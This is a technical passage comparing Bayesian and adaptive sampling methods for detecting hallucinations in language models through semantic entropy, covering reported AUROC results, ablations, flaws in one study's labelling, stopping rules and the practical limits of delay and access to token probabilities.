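The tests used the stored answers described earlier, except those for the 200 prompts used to obtain the prior. When every question had the same number of resamples, the average AUROC over the four datasets was as follows.

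| Model | 2 resamples: plug-in / Bayesian | 5 resamples: plug-in / Bayesian |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.681 / 0.763 | 0.767 / 0.790 |
| Llama 3.2 | 0.677 / 0.751 | 0.769 / 0.783 |
| Mistral | 0.674 / 0.733 | 0.759 / 0.771 |

The Bayesian estimate was better in all 12 pairings of model and dataset, by an average of 0.07 with two resamples and 0.016 with five. Access to probabilities alone doesn't explain the gain. Semantic entropy that weights clusters by the probabilities of their answers averaged 0.696 with two resamples, slightly above the plug-in estimate's 0.677, and did worse than the plug-in estimate with five.

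With only two resamples, the Bayesian estimate can do worse than a score that takes less computation. For Mistral on SQuAD, the likelihood of one low-temperature answer had an AUROC of 0.698, compared with 0.667 for the Bayesian estimate from two resamples.

Letting the number of resamples vary adds to the advantage. In the published version, Ciosek and colleagues report that their method needs 53% of the usual number of samples to reach the same AUROC (59% in the preprint). That saving comes from both the better estimator and the adaptive budget.

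The saving in samples also sounds larger than the difference in accuracy that produces it. The AUROC curve is nearly flat after five resamples, so a detector that scores 0.02 higher at the same number of resamples can match one that uses several more. A user who is satisfied with the accuracy of five plain resamples can save far fewer.

Learning the prior took 20,000 generations for each model and dataset, if the program used all 100 stored answers to each of the 200 prompts. The prior saves about five resamples per question, so it reduces the total number of generations only after about 4,000 questions. A prior learned from fewer answers per prompt would take fewer generations but would miss some rare meanings.

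### Steering the extra samples

A second method, from *Efficient Hallucination Detection* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026), needs no training prompts and chooses its extra samples more deliberately. It keeps the Dirichlet belief, the probability bounds and the rule of sampling until the variance drops below $\gamma$, but changes how the program estimates the number of meanings and how it finds new ones.

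The program starts with one ordinary resample. It deletes each token in turn and weights that token by how much the deletion changes the meaning of the sentence. It then uses these weights to calculate a perplexity, which measures how many options the model was in effect choosing among. If all the weight falls on one name, and the model gave that name a probability of 0.25, the perplexity is 4 and the program starts from a prior centred on four meanings.

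To produce each further sample, the program takes an existing answer, replaces an important token with one of the three most probable alternatives and has the model write the rest. It weights the new answer by the probability of the substituted token, as in the method of Aichberger and colleagues.

After adding the weighted counts, the program rescales the belief to be as certain as if every sample had counted in full, which seems to overstate the evidence. An answer with a weight of 0.05 reduces the variance as much as a whole observation would, so sampling may stop too soon. Sun and colleagues say that the weights keep the estimate unbiased, but the weights depend on the assumption about token choice that Aichberger and colleagues themselves called strong.

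They tested three models with 7 to 24 billion parameters on CoQA, TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions. They adjusted $\gamma$ so that the average number of samples matched that of the fixed methods. The table shows the AUROC averaged over all 12 pairings of model and dataset.

| Method | 2 samples | 5 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, random samples | 0.700 | 0.800 |
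| Semantic entropy, steered samples | 0.710 | 0.810 |
| Adaptive method | 0.800 | 0.861 |

Sun and colleagues claim that the method needs about 50% fewer samples when the budget is small. The averages support this, since two adaptive samples did as well as five random ones. They also report a 12.6% improvement with two samples, which is relative to the steered method's average and equals a gain of 0.089 in AUROC.

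They also removed one component at a time, using Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA:

| Version | 2 samples | 5 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.855 | 0.913 |
| No steering | 0.823 | 0.892 |
| Simpler prior on the number of meanings | 0.812 | 0.878 |
| Same number of samples for every question | 0.798 | 0.885 |
| Same number, and no Bayesian estimate | 0.759 | 0.866 |

Here, varying the number of samples improved detection by 0.057 when the average was two samples per question and by 0.028 when it was five. This is the most direct evidence that adaptive stopping helps detection, though it comes from one model and one dataset.

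The study's method of labelling hallucinations probably raises the AUROC of every score it tests. GPT-4.1 judged three sampled responses to each question, and the question counted as a hallucination if any of them was wrong. A question that the model answers correctly 80% of the time has a 49% chance of being labelled a hallucination. Three responses that contradict each other can't all be right, so the label partly records disagreement, which is also what the scores measure. The AUROCs therefore aren't comparable with those from studies that judge one answer. Some are also based on very few questions that weren't labelled hallucinations. For example, Llama-2-7B was counted as hallucinating on 98.5% of SimpleQA.

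### Precision where it changes nothing

Both methods aim to estimate every question's entropy to the same precision, but a system that only has to decide whether to flag an answer doesn't need that. If the threshold is 0.5 nats and the estimate is 1.5 with a standard deviation of 0.3, more samples are very unlikely to change the decision, whereas they easily could if the estimate were 0.55 with the same standard deviation. A rule designed for this decision would stop sampling once the estimate is several standard deviations from the threshold, even if the estimate is still imprecise.

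A counting rule can save samples without changing any verdict. Suppose the program flags an answer if at most seven of ten resamples support it. It can stop after three contradictions or eight supporting answers, whichever comes first, because the remaining resamples can't change the verdict. In the earlier mixture of right and wrong answers, this takes 8.1 resamples on average instead of ten. The saving is modest because a clear question still needs eight supporting answers before the program can stop.

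The published tests don't measure this kind of efficiency. AUROC rewards getting the order right far from any threshold as well as near it.

*Optimal Bayesian Stopping for Efficient Inference of Consistent LLM Answers* uses similar tools for a different goal, which is to find a model's most common answer with fewer samples. Its rule stops sampling once one answer is clearly the most common, and the paper proves that tracking only the two largest counts is enough to be optimal in the long run. The rule gives little indication of how far to trust that answer. If a model gives one answer 60% of the time and five others 8% each, the rule identifies the most common answer quickly, although 40% of resamples contradict it.

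### What early stopping does to consistent errors

When a model consistently gives the same wrong answer, its samples agree as they would on a clear question, so an adaptive program draws the fewest samples there. Suppose each resample has a 95% chance of matching the original answer when that answer is a consistent error, and a 99% chance when it is right. Ten resamples then show some disagreement on 40% of the errors and 10% of the right answers. The two-stage rule stops after three resamples if they agree, which skips the seven that might have separated the two groups. It finds disagreement on only 14% of the errors and 3% of the right answers.

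*Knowing When to Stop* addresses a similar problem in adaptive model testing, with a rule that repeats each test item until the estimate is precise or stable enough. In an evaluation of 200 items with ten planned runs each, the rule cut the number of trials by 57% to 97%, but it stops less readily for weak models, for which rare successes matter most. A hallucination detector would similarly need to avoid stopping too early when disagreement is rare. The compute saved could be used to gather other evidence on questions where all the samples agree, such as an answer from a second model, which is likely to expose more of the first model's consistent errors than seven more samples from the first model would.

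### Delay and access

Adaptive sampling reduces computation but can lengthen the wait. A program can request ten resamples at once and receive them all in about the time the slowest one takes. If it draws them one at a time, as both Bayesian methods do, five resamples take about five times as long as one. Drawing them in batches is a compromise. In the mixture used for the two-stage rule, 73% of questions need one batch and the rest need two. The delay matters for a chatbot whose user is waiting, but hardly matters for checking a stored collection of answers overnight.

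Access to the model is the harder limit. If the provider withholds token probabilities, the Bayesian estimate must use counts, a single resample adds no information to it, and the stopping rule lacks the bounds it needs to stop early on clear questions. Steering requires even more access.

The bounds fail for reasoning models even when probabilities are available. In the earlier Tay Bridge example, the model wrote either 1879 or 1878 with a probability of 0.99, depending on its chain of reasoning. If those figures were lower bounds, two conflicting answers would each have at least 99% of the total probability. The valid bound is the answer's probability multiplied by that of the whole chain before it, which is too small to be useful. A two-stage rule based on counting is more practical for these models, and it saves the most money on them because each resample is expensive.
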